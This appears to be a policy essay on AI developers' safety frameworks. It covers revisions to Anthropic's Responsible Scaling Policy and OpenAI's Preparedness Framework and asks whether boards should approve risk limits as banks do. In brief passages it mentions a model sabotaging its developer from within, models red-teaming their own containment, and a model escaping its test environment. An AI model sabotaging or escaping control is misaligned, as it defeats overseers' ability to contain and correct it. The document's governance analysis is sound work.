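*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, pointed out two gaps. The framework contained very little about the tests OpenAI would use to decide whether a model had reached a threshold, which leaves much of the measurement to managers. It also did not yet specify how the company would respond to Critical capabilities, a gap that became urgent in 2026 with Astra.

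### Anthropic's security standard, May 2025

A month after OpenAI's update, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic applies its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards to models that could, for example, help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The security standard is meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

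Before version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state, so a skilled engineer who stole the weights to sell them was now outside the standard too. The change came shortly before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3.

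Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves many people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to find a general way around the safeguards than to steal the weights. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they added little to the risk. For the threats from automated AI research, its main concern was that a model might sabotage the company from within, which does not generally depend on theft.

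These arguments are partly persuasive, but a single thief could publish the weights, giving many people a model without safeguards. The timing also raises doubts, because a company that relaxes a standard just before having to meet it may have studied the threat more closely or may have found the standard too hard to meet, and the new wording would not show which.

Anthropic described the change as a "minor revision" to a footnote. At a bank, managers might have decided that a minor revision was not "significant" and made it without a board vote. Anthropic had announced in 2023 that its board must approve changes after consulting the Trust, so the directors should have voted on this one. The changelog records the reasons for the change but not who approved it.

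### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge, February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the old pledge as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures to keep risks below acceptable levels. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the earlier version in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For the most dangerous capabilities, the recommendations ask developers to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic aspires to advance these recommendations but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

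Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may still pause in that case, but it is not obliged to.

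Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one developer's pause could make the world less safe if less careful developers continued and determined the pace of development. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also said in its announcement that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The Risk Reports and roadmap support that claim, but they offer a different kind of protection from the old pledge, because a company can report candidly that a risk is high and then proceed.

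Anthropic's board very probably approved version 3.0. The rule announced in 2023 required its approval, the current policy still does, and a board member publicly defended the more flexible approach. The changelog records no vote and refers readers to the announcement for the reasoning behind the rewrite. On this evidence, management had the board's approval when it loosened the policy by ending the pause pledge. Copying the banks' requirement for board approval would not have prevented this change, because Anthropic already had that requirement.

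The Trust's formal role was advisory. Under the rule, it could object before the board voted but had no veto, and the changelog does not record what it recommended. Two months later, in version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. These additions may help the Trust notice a bad decision, but they do not let it block a change to the policy.

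### Moving the thresholds afterwards

Anthropic issued four more versions of its safety framework between April and July 2026, and three of them changed a capability threshold. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 revised the threshold for automated AI research, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under the amendment rule, the board had to approve all four versions.

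The threshold for automated research is especially important because it defines a "highly capable" model, and so determines when the two remaining promises to delay apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic counts a doubling of the rate of progress as dramatic. In its example, researchers normally triple their computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

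In July, Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose that a year's gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without advanced AI tools, and that the tools bring it back up to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains, but the rate is the same as before the slowdown. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants the threshold to capture the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate might simply continue.

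That reading is defensible, and Anthropic published it with its reasons. But a board can decide a great deal by approving a technical definition. Version 3.4 deleted no promises, but it narrowed the circumstances in which a promise to delay applies, and a director who looked only for deletions would miss that. In April, Anthropic had described its changes to the same threshold as mostly clarifications, while acknowledging that some were substantive. Directors would need somebody to work through examples like this one before they voted.

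### OpenAI's rewrite after Hugging Face, August 2026

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026. Axios reported that the company gave as its reason that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face the month before.

When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical two weeks later, it still used the April 2025 version. Waiting for the new text could have delayed the stronger safeguards that a Critical rating requires, but applying the old rules required an unusual amount of judgment.

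OpenAI's practice became stricter during the autumn. By 18 November, it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training. A model now needed one safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also concluded that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it had teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the new containment system. It held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

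These changes are a reason not to require a board vote for every revision. Executives who discover that a model can escape its test environment should cut off its internet access that day. Banks already let executives take less risk than the board allows, so a bank with a risk appetite of $6bn can limit its risk to $4bn without asking its directors. An AI company could likewise let executives tighten safeguards immediately and require the board's consent only to loosen them. Some changes would be hard to classify, because a rewrite can strengthen containment and weaken the rules for releasing a model at the same time.

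### Voluntary steps outside the policy

Executives can also make a promise without adding it to the framework. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The delay is meant to slow down AI systems that help to build their successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own period over time. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January to improve its safeguards.

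In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the voluntary measures first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". The Responsible Scaling Policy's amendment rule does not protect the waiting period until Anthropic writes it into the policy. Until then, executives could shorten the period from 14 days to seven without the vote required for even minor changes to the policy.

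## The case for treating the framework as a board-owned risk appetite statement

Since at least 2022, AI governance researchers have urged developers to borrow risk management practices from older industries such as banking and aviation. Collectively, they have proposed a written limit on risk, a risk officer outside the research and product teams, and a board that oversees executives' decisions. The idea that directors should vote on the limit comes mostly from banking, but much of the researchers' reasoning supports it.

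### What researchers have proposed

The most detailed plan for a written limit comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask each developer to begin by setting a *risk tolerance*, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. This resembles a bank's risk appetite, except that it concerns harm to society rather than the company's own losses. They would eventually like developers to express this tolerance as probability times severity, but for now they would accept the probability of a described event, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

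Engineers can do little with a figure like that until someone connects it to things they can measure. Campos and colleagues use a *key risk indicator* to track danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a *key control indicator* to track protection, such as how well the company guards the model against theft. The developer pairs them so that once a model reaches a certain score, protection must reach a certain level. If it cannot, development stops until it can. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, needs security level 3 on a published scale to keep the chance of $500m in economic damage below 1% a year.

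Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the required protection determine the third. Suppose experts estimate that a criminal group with free use of the 60% model would have a 10% chance each year of causing $500m in damage. To stay within a 1% tolerance, the company's safeguards must be 90% reliable at keeping such groups away from the model (10% × 10% = 1%). If a stronger model raises the experts' estimate to 25%, the safeguards must be 96% reliable (25% × 4% = 1%). But if managers decide that the original estimate should have been 5%, 80% reliability is enough (5% × 20% = 1%). Because the tolerance is 1% in all three cases, a board that voted only on the tolerance would control rather little. It would also need some say over the paired thresholds.

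Campos and colleagues also describe the tolerance as a budget. A developer that wants to improve its models' coding could allocate more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other risks, much as the invented bank divides its $6bn among lending, mortgages and trading.

Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the total risk tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration does this for aircraft, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until AI regulators do something similar, Campos and colleagues want developers to set and document their own tolerance and consult the public about it. In their plan, the board oversees senior managers' decisions about risk, but they do not ask the board to approve the tolerance.

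Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), researchers at GovAI, trust risk estimates less. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they recommend that companies define how much risk would be too much and use that figure to help set capability thresholds. Companies would base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. They too regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the figure. Both groups of researchers consider a limit that the company sets for itself second best, whether its executives or its directors choose it.

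In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, one of the GovAI researchers, assigns responsibility for AI risks using a model common in banks. Research and product teams manage the risks they create, risk and compliance staff support and challenge them, and internal auditors check everyone's work and report to the board. A chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett mentions risk appetite only in passing, as something managers and directors can define once they know the company's main risks.

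Ben Robinson and James Ginns's proposal in *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies* comes closest to the banks' document. According to ChatGPT's summary of their report, posted in Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *GPT-4o*, they recommend that companies write risk appetite statements and set up a central risk team under a chief risk officer, who would report on risk to the board. They also want directors to champion risk management throughout the company. The summary is weaker evidence than the report itself, and it does not mention who would approve the statements.

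Industry guidance allows for a board vote on changes to a framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* suggests that a company may describe, "if appropriate", the "special approvals required to make changes" to its framework, but it does not specify whose approval.

### Why directors should vote on it

Suppose an AI developer has adopted the rule from the fictional example. It promises not to release or further train any model that scores 60% or more on Cybench until security reaches level 3. Its new model scores 63%, and its security is at level 2. Upgrading to level 3 will take four months, and the launch is three weeks away.

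The head of product will be tempted to conclude that 70% would have been a better threshold. She may be right, but she is the wrong person to decide, because her bonus and a year of her work depend on the answer. Koessler and colleagues list preventing this kind of motivated reasoning as one benefit of setting limits in advance. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of their risk work before the final training run, partly so that the pressure of a release date does not weaken the safeguards.

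A limit set in advance helps only if the executive who set it cannot move it later. Campos and colleagues argue that senior managers, left to themselves, can focus too much on short-term performance, and that the board has the specific task of looking further ahead. Directors may also want to launch a product, but they are at least judging someone else's proposal.

A vote also takes time. To raise the threshold from 60% to 70%, the head of product has to explain in writing why 60% was wrong, wait for a meeting, and answer questions from directors who can refuse. An argument that seemed compelling three weeks before a launch may look weaker by then. If the argument is good, the company loses a few days, or perhaps a few weeks if the directors are hard to assemble.

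The vote also leaves a record. If criminals later use the model, an auditor or a court can find out who asked for the higher threshold and what the directors knew when they agreed. Campos and colleagues write that developers currently set their tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, in a way most outsiders cannot follow. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a means of holding companies to account, which gives outsiders more reason to care who can rewrite them. But outsiders would learn little from the board's minutes unless the company published them or an authority could demand them.

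Directors cannot judge a proposal well if all their information comes from the person making it. Schuett argues that they need "an independent ally in the company". Campos and colleagues add that employees at every level have reasons to pass on good news, and that little bad news may reach the top. At the invented developer, the head of product might tell the board that 63% is within the test's margin of error. A risk officer could add that two other test runs produced 66% and 67%. This works only if the risk officer runs none of the projects she assesses, which Campos and colleagues make a condition of the job.

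Few AI companies seem to have had such a person. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a non-profit's assessment of AI companies, gave four of five companies a score of zero for having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. All five scored zero for having an established central risk function. They did better on reporting risk data to senior managers and the board. Only one company scored zero on this, and the best scored 75%. Directors were receiving some information, but probably not from someone as independent as a bank's chief risk executive.

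Internal auditors could give directors another source of information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that they would give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warns that senior managers can capture them. There is little evidence that any of this reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three-lines model works, although 75% of the internal auditors in a 2015 survey said that their organisations used it. A survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but this is evidence about perceptions rather than actual risk. The case for a risk officer and auditors rests mainly on common sense about who has a motive to speak up.

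An annual review addresses a slower problem. Campos and colleagues worry that without a defined tolerance, risk will keep rising as models improve and safeguards fall behind. Each new model might be only slightly more dangerous than the previous one, so no single decision would look reckless. A yearly vote requires somebody to defend the total risk, and directors can ask why a threshold that made sense a year earlier still does.

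An annual vote may be too infrequent for this industry. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a 2024 estimate that major models were released about every 110 days, which would put three releases between one vote and the next. The banks' rule on earlier reviews would help. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to revise their thresholds whenever open-ended testing reveals an unforeseen danger, and such a discovery would be a natural trigger for an early review.

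### A model clause for an AI developer

International standards on risk management would be an obvious place to look for wording. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds that they are often abstract, that their authors did not have frontier AI in mind, and that they change too slowly. The bank rules are more specific about who decides what. Translated for an AI developer as literally as possible, they would read roughly as follows:

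1. The board approves a written risk appetite statement that sets out how much risk of severe harm the company will accept, in numbers where it can measure the risk and in words where it cannot. The board reviews and approves the statement at least once a year, and sooner if the company's models, or the ways people use them, change materially.
2. The safety framework lists the capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one requires. Together these must keep the company's total risk within the statement.
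3. The board or its risk committee approves the framework and any significant change to it. Executives may take less risk than the framework allows without asking.
4. A chief risk officer, who runs no research or product team, compares the company's risk with the statement and reports to the board at least quarterly. The officer has unrestricted access to the board and must tell it about any material disagreement with the chief executive. The board approves the officer's appointment, removal and pay.
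5. If the company trains or releases a model without the required safeguards, staff grade the breach by severity, inform the people listed in a written procedure and record how the company will resolve it. The risk officer promptly tells the board about any material breach that could take the company past its risk appetite.

The second paragraph is the loosest translation, because a bank can add a $1bn trading limit to a $3bn lending limit and compare the total with its risk appetite, while a 60% score on Cybench can't be meaningfully added to a score in biology. The rest transfers fairly easily because it concerns who must get approval from whom.

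### Seven ways to launch the same model

The executives at the hypothetical developer want to launch the 63% model on time, with security still at level 2. They could do this in seven ways, which the clause treats very differently.

| Move | What the executives do | What the clause requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a threshold | Raise 60% to 70% | Board vote, if the change is significant |
| Delete a pause commitment | Replace the promise to pause with a promise to publish a risk report | Board vote |
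| Narrow a safeguard's definition | Exclude theft by employees from level 3, which the company then meets | Board vote, if the change is significant |
| Change an evaluation method | Give the model fewer attempts at each task, so that it scores 58% | Usually neither a vote nor a special report |
| Grant a one-off waiver | Launch this model at level 2 and keep the rule for the next one | Report, if the breach is serious enough |
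| Use an existing clause about rivals | Point to a competitor that launched a similar model at level 2 | Neither |
| Reinterpret a term | Decide that a preview for business customers is not a "release" | Neither, unless the risk officer objects |

Deleting the commitment to pause is the clearest case, because an executive would struggle to present the removal of one of the framework's main promises as a routine update. The directors might still agree to it, as Anthropic's very probably did in February 2026, but they would have to do so knowingly.

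Raising the threshold by ten points looks just as serious. Executives could make such a change harder to recognise by replacing the number with a description, such as "the hacking ability of a skilled professional", and calling this a clarification. The directors can guard against this by putting the thresholds they care about most into the risk appetite statement. The executives would then have to ask them for a change of any size.

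The narrower definition of level 3 is a borderline case. The security team could offer reasons much like those Anthropic gave for narrowing its own security standard, and the edit might again be a single footnote. If whoever makes the edit considers it minor, the directors may not see it until the yearly review, several months after the launch.

A new evaluation method does not change the framework's text, just as a new way of calculating stress loss does not change a bank's risk appetite statement. The directors should hear about any material disagreement between the risk officer and the research team over the number of attempts used in an evaluation, but they probably will not hear about the number if the risk officer agrees with it or is never told. A board that wanted control over the number could write it into the statement.

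When the company waives a rule, the rule stays in force and the company breaches it, so staff have to grade the breach and record how they will deal with it. The directors would have to vote only if the launch would take the company's total risk above the figure in the statement. Otherwise, they might receive an accurate report only after customers are already using the model. A board may also allow the framework to let the chief executive grant exceptions, in which case the waiver is not a breach.

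The directors consented to the rival clause when they approved the framework that contains it, so using it requires no new vote. But a fixed figure in the statement would still apply. If the directors have accepted a 1% chance of $500m in damage and the launch would raise it to 2%, the executives cannot use a competitor's behaviour to justify the difference. This is a good reason to put even a rough number in the statement, although somebody has to estimate the 2% honestly.

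Reinterpreting a word is probably the hardest change to notice, because the text, the test and the score all stay the same. The executives can sincerely believe that a preview is not a release, and a board vote on the wording does not settle what it means in practice.

Read literally, then, the clause guarantees a vote on only one of the seven moves.

### Who decides what counts as significant

An executive in a hurry will choose the option that needs the least permission. Whether edits to the threshold and the definition need the board's permission depends on who interprets the word "significant". At a bank the risk unit does so first, but at a company without one, the judgment is likely to fall to the executives who want the change. The head of product could then describe the move from 60% to 70% as a recalibration that doesn't need the board's approval, and the board's right to approve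 significant changes would have little effect.

Anthropic avoids this problem by requiring its board to approve every change to its policy. Under the same rule, the invented developer's board would have to approve the new threshold, the deleted pause and the narrower definition, whatever the executives called them. The rule would not cover the other four moves, which leave the text unaltered, so the definition of "change" matters as much as that of "significant".

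A stricter clause could define both words by their effect. For instance, a change would be significant if it let the company train, release or use any current or planned model with weaker safeguards than before. This would apply whether the company had changed the text, the test, the meaning of a word or only its treatment of one model. All seven moves would then need a vote, because each puts the 63% model on sale with security at level 2.

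This definition would sometimes send good decisions to the board for approval. Researchers may find that the old test counted lucky guesses as successes, and that the model scores 58% on a better one. A board that had to vote on every such improvement would soon be overwhelmed or stop reading the proposals. A compromise would let the risk officer approve a new test immediately, so that researchers could improve their methods without waiting for a board meeting. Until the directors had seen both scores, the company would keep applying the safeguards required by the old result, and no launch could depend on the new one.

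Somebody other than the executive proposing a change should classify it. The risk officer is the natural choice, and doubtful cases should go to the board. Internal auditors could check her decisions afterwards. Schuett suggests that internal auditors review a company's main policies for ways staff could get around them. Gomez and colleagues include release decisions and the power to override controls among the subjects of an audit. They also rate governance audits as cheaper than model audits and less likely to delay a release.

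Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are already expected to assess their own risk processes and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. That assessment could include an audit of changes to the framework. The auditors would review all the changes the company had labelled minor during the year and check whether December's models would have passed under January's rules. If a model passed only under the later rules, at least one of those changes should have gone to the board.

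## The case against copying the bank model

Bankers have complained about risk appetite rules since regulators began writing them, but they object mostly to how detailed the rules are. An AI company could have its directors vote on a risk appetite statement and leave out much of that detail. Two other objections are harder to answer. A vote by directors may reassure people without doing much to control risk, and AI may change too fast for a board that meets a few times a year.

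### Directors doing managers' work

A director who spends her time approving procedures has less time to ask whether the company is heading for trouble. She may also find it harder to criticise a decision she helped make. The problem could be worse at an AI company, because few directors know enough to judge how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task. If a rule requires them to vote on such things anyway, they will probably vote for whatever the research team recommends.

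The Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial institutions, made a similar argument in September 2013, while the Financial Stability Board (FSB) was still drafting its Principles. In the draft, the FSB asked directors to "discuss and determine actions to be taken, if any" after a limit breach. Portilla (2013), the Institute's director of regulatory affairs, replied in *IIF Response to FSB's Principles for Effective Risk Appetite Framework* that a board meets only periodically and does not manage risk day to day. He argued that managers needed flexibility because nobody can know in advance what will cause a breach or which remedy will reduce the risk.

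Suppose a bank's traders go $0.3bn over their limit in June. Selling quickly might reduce the bank's risk, or it might drive down the price of everything the bank has left to sell. A director who last saw the figures in a quarterly report is badly placed to decide whether to sell quickly.

Portilla also wanted the FSB to list the required tasks and let each firm decide who did them. He thought directors would learn more from reports of results that had exceeded the risk appetite, or soon might, than from comparing actual risk with every limit.

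The FSB seems to have accepted part of this, because its final version that November leaves the choice of remedy to the managers.

Some commenters on the OCC's 2014 draft made the same complaint, although many supported its broader goals. The OCC had written that the board should "ensure" an effective framework, which sounded like a guarantee. In the final guidelines, it wrote instead that the board should "require" managers to establish and implement one.

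### The OCC's proposal to exempt most banks

Eleven years later, the OCC accepted much of the industry's view. In December 2025 it proposed raising the size threshold for the heightened standards from $50bn to $700bn. It criticised the standards' "extreme prescriptiveness" and suggested that the burden might be justified only for the largest and most complex banks. It argued that directors of the exempt banks would have more time for their core responsibilities, such as overseeing strategy, senior managers and material risks, and that these banks could design frameworks to suit their own business and try new ways of managing risk.

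The OCC, which wrote the guidelines, complained in particular that they give the board an "expansive administrative role". It gave three examples of what the board approves: the risk governance framework and any significant changes to it, the risk appetite statement, and a programme for developing and replacing senior staff. An AI company copying the bank model would give its board the first two powers, so opponents of the idea can quote the OCC's complaint.

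The change would reduce the number of banks under the guidelines from 38 to eight, by the OCC's count. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) counts organisations rather than banks, and describes a fall from 31 to five. Both counts are right, because one organisation can own several banks. If an organisation owns a very large national bank and a small one, the guidelines apply to both.

The American Bankers Association supported the higher threshold but argued that the same reasoning justified scrapping the guidelines altogether, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges OCC to rescind heightened supervisory standards threshold* (2026). The association suggested that if the OCC wanted to keep some of the guidelines, the agency should reissue them as nonbinding guidance. The OCC had invited comments on both possibilities.

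The proposal does not appear to have become final. It was not on the OCC's list of final rules for 2026 in early September, and no final version seems to have followed during the autumn.

The OCC did withdraw a related set of guidelines that April, on how large banks should plan to recover from severe financial stress. It applied them in 2016 to banks with at least $50bn in assets, raised the threshold to $250bn in 2018 and lowered it to $100bn in 2024, less than two years before withdrawing them (OCC, 2026). Regulators revise their own rules too, so an AI company that gave its board a vote only because a regulator asked for one might not keep the vote for long.

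### Objecting to the vote or to the federal rule

A company can accept most of the industry's criticism and still give its directors a vote, because the critics object to a long list of duties and only a few of them would stop executives from loosening a safety framework on their own.

| Task for directors | The critics' complaint | Needed to stop executives loosening a framework alone? |
|---|---|---|
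| Choose the remedy for each breach | Managers know more and can act sooner | No |
| Compare every limit with actual risk | Reports of actual or likely excesses are more useful | No |
| Approve plans for developing and replacing senior staff | This is administration | No, apart from the chief risk officer's post |
| Approve the risk appetite statement | This is administration | Yes |
| Approve significant changes to the framework | This is administration | Yes |

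The bankers of 2013 did not object to board approval itself. Portilla strongly agreed that the board has an important role in overseeing the risk appetite framework. He reported that boards increasingly approved the risk appetite statement together with the business strategy and capital plans, and he presented this as a good way to keep the three consistent.

But his request that each firm decide who does what would cause trouble at an AI company, which could let executives approve the changes they themselves want. Even a short rule that left nearly everything else open would have to specify who approves changes.

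The OCC's 2025 position is more awkward for supporters of a board vote, because the OCC called the vote itself administrative. But it did not propose abolishing the vote for the banks that could do the most damage. It also expects the exempt banks to maintain robust frameworks, and it noted that the Federal Reserve has its own rules and guidance on risk committees and boards at companies that own banks.

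The OCC also asked whether a lighter version of the guidelines should still apply to the exempt banks. In its example, the smaller exempt banks would keep the standards on strategic plans, risk appetite statements, talent management and pay. The larger ones would also keep the standards on limits and on reviewing the risk appetite, which include the board's annual approval. The smaller banks would therefore still be expected to have a risk appetite statement, but their boards would not be expected to approve it each year.

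An AI developer whose model can break into well-defended systems has more in common with the eight largest banks than with the 30 the OCC would exempt. The argument for exempting a medium-sized bank is that its failure would do limited harm, which is hard to claim for such a model. A fairer objection is that even a large AI company is organised more simply than a bank with hundreds of branches, and so needs fewer procedures.

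The paperwork does not look prohibitive either. The OCC estimates that record-keeping for the whole set of guidelines takes 3,776 hours per bank, roughly two people's work for a year, and an AI company would need perhaps a quarter of those guidelines. The estimate leaves out the time directors spend reading and arguing, but a yearly vote on one document and a few votes on amendments should take them only days.

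Opponents might also cite the OCC's November 2026 framework for examining banks' use of AI, which does not require banks to adopt a separate risk appetite for AI, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. But the OCC was addressing companies that use AI, and it wants them to manage the risk within their existing frameworks. A company that develops AI may not have a risk appetite statement to which it could add AI risk.

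### A false sense of control

The second objection is that a board vote could make matters worse. Directors, employees and the public may already suspect that nobody has the risk under control. Once they can point to a signed document, some of them will stop asking whether the risk is under control.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made this kind of criticism in "The risk management of nothing" (2009), an essay on the financial crisis. He criticized enterprise risk management, in which a company gathers all its risks into one system and compares them with a single risk appetite. On this view, a company works rather like a thermostat. Senior people set the risk appetite, staff measure the risks, and controls correct any difference.

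Power thought this idea of risk appetite was impoverished and contributed to the intellectual failure behind the crisis. People within a company have different appetites for risk. The head of trading at the invented bank may want to risk far more than $6bn, because her bonus depends on profit, while the head of compliance would prefer $4bn. How much risk the bank takes depends on how they and their colleagues settle such differences every week, and the approved figure can hide that they never settled them.

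He also argued that the method encourages managers to produce evidence that an auditor can check. It is easier to show that the right person signed each form than that the company understood its risks. And because each company looks mainly at itself, it can miss dangers that arise from its connections with other companies.

This last criticism applies strongly to AI. Suppose the boards of ten developers each accept a 1% chance per year that their company's models enable an attack costing $500m. Each board might consider that risk modest, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. No board approved that combined risk, and none could reduce it much on its own. Most of the damage would fall on people who had no vote on any of these decisions.

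Bankers have found a similar problem inside a single firm. Portilla warned that risk limits are "non-additive", because losses in one business line can offset gains in another. Suppose a bank's mortgage business would lose $2bn in a recession. Its traders hold a position that would gain $0.8bn in a recession and lose $0.8bn in a boom, so the bank would lose $1.2bn overall in a recession. Executives then move $0.4bn of the traders' loss limit to mortgages, and both businesses adjust to their new limits. The bank would now lose $2bn in a recession, even though the sum of the two limits hasn't changed.

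| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage limit | $2bn | $2.4bn |
| Trading limit | $0.8bn | $0.4bn |
| Sum of limits | $2.8bn | $2.8bn |
| Mortgage loss in a recession | $2bn | $2.4bn |
| Trading gain in a recession | $0.8bn | $0.4bn |
| Whole bank's loss in a recession | $1.2bn | $2bn |

The sum of the limits stays the same while the loss in a recession rises by two-thirds. A director who checked only the sum would be wrongly reassured. An AI company's directors could make a similar mistake if a model fell just short of the thresholds for hacking and for working without supervision, and nobody asked what it could do with both abilities together.

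Some evidence also suggests that banks wrote poor statements. The consultancy Tapestry Networks (2013) spent a year talking to almost 40 directors and risk executives from 20 global banks and to 25 regulators and supervisors. One supervisor had read many of the largest banks' risk appetite statements and had seen "only one doing a decent job". A chief risk officer doubted that the industry agreed on what a statement was. These remarks are anonymous and date from a period when many banks were writing their first statements. They may not apply to later ones, but they are relevant to AI companies, which would also be new to writing them.

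The best reply starts from Power's own remedy. He still wanted companies to discuss risk appetite, but he wanted boards and regulators to treat it as the result of a continuing process inside the company, involving values as well as measurements. A vote can be part of that process if the argument happens first. Portilla described a good framework as the product of repeated discussion among directors, managers and the people who run each business. Without that discussion, he thought, the business lines would not regard the limits as their own.

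The model clause's rule on reporting disagreements protects a little against false comfort, because directors who hear that two senior people disagree about a threshold will find it hard to treat that threshold as a neutral fact. Directors could also ask once a year which projects managers had delayed or dropped because of the framework. If nobody can name one, the thresholds may be too generous, or staff may be ignoring them.

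AI safety frameworks can give false comfort even without board approval. AI companies already publish frameworks that reassure people, and executives can sign a document as carelessly as directors can. The main danger is that outsiders will trust a board's approval more than they should. A government might, for instance, decide not to intervene at a company because its directors have approved a policy. Bank supervisors are supposed to check the substance behind a board's approval, which is worth less where nobody does this.

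This reply does not deal with the ten developers. A board can decide how much risk its own company adds, but only governments, or an agreement among the companies, could limit the total risk.

### Faster than a board's calendar

AI developers have presented their frameworks as provisional from the start. When Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, it contrasted its safety levels with the relatively stable laboratory biosafety levels, and said that the pace of AI would almost certainly require quick revisions. OpenAI called its framework a living document. Google DeepMind described its first version as exploratory and expected it to change substantially as the company learned more.

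Events have mostly supported the case against copying the bank model. A board that voted in January 2026 and next looked at the subject in January 2027 would have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, the first Critical rating and OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework. The company may also release something dangerous before the directors meet if a threshold is too high, or withhold a model that hospitals or power companies need to find flaws in their software before attackers do if it is too low.

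The strongest version of the objection is that when approval is slow to get, executives can leave details out of the document to avoid seeking it. Anthropic's decision in 2024 to stop specifying its tests in advance may be an example of an approval requirement leading to a vaguer policy. A board that insisted on approving everything could end up with a framework that had almost no substance.

Banks address the calendar part of this objection by bringing the board's yearly review forward when risk changes materially. Under the OCC's standard, independent risk management should also update the wider framework "as often as needed to address improvements in industry risk management practices". The OCC has asked whether it should revise that standard, but an AI company could adopt the principle either way. A serious security incident or a model reaching a new threshold could trigger a review.

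The board also does not need to move as fast as the activity it oversees. A bank's directors approve the outer limit on risk rather than each trade, and that limit should change much less often. Portilla wanted risk appetite frameworks to have "continuity and stability" and also to adapt when business conditions change. An AI company could divide its framework in the same way. The directors would approve how much harm the company is willing to risk and what each threshold is meant to prevent, while specialists would choose the tests, subject to the risk officer's approval. This would remove much of the incentive to write a vague policy, because improving a test would no longer require a board meeting.

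Executives could tighten safeguards without a vote, so the difficult case is an urgent loosening. Suppose that on a Monday attackers are exploiting a flaw in hospital software. The company has a model that could find and repair the flaw, but its framework prohibits the model's release. A committee of three directors could hold a call on Tuesday and allow a few hospitals to use the model for two weeks. The old rule would then apply again unless the directors renewed the exception. The hospitals would lose a day, which might matter a great deal, but an executive could not make the exception permanent.

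The best evidence that a board can keep up comes from Anthropic, which issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, each of which needed the directors' approval. To approve them that quickly, the directors may have been unusually diligent, or they may have approved whatever they were given.

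## Whether an AI capability threshold can work as a risk limit

A trading limit caps an amount of risk, but a capability threshold describes what a model can do, and companies use it to decide when to add safeguards. A model can therefore cross a threshold without anyone breaking a rule. Directors could still build a usable limit around a threshold, but they would have to choose carefully what to cap and rely on much guesswork.

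### Limits, triggers and breaches

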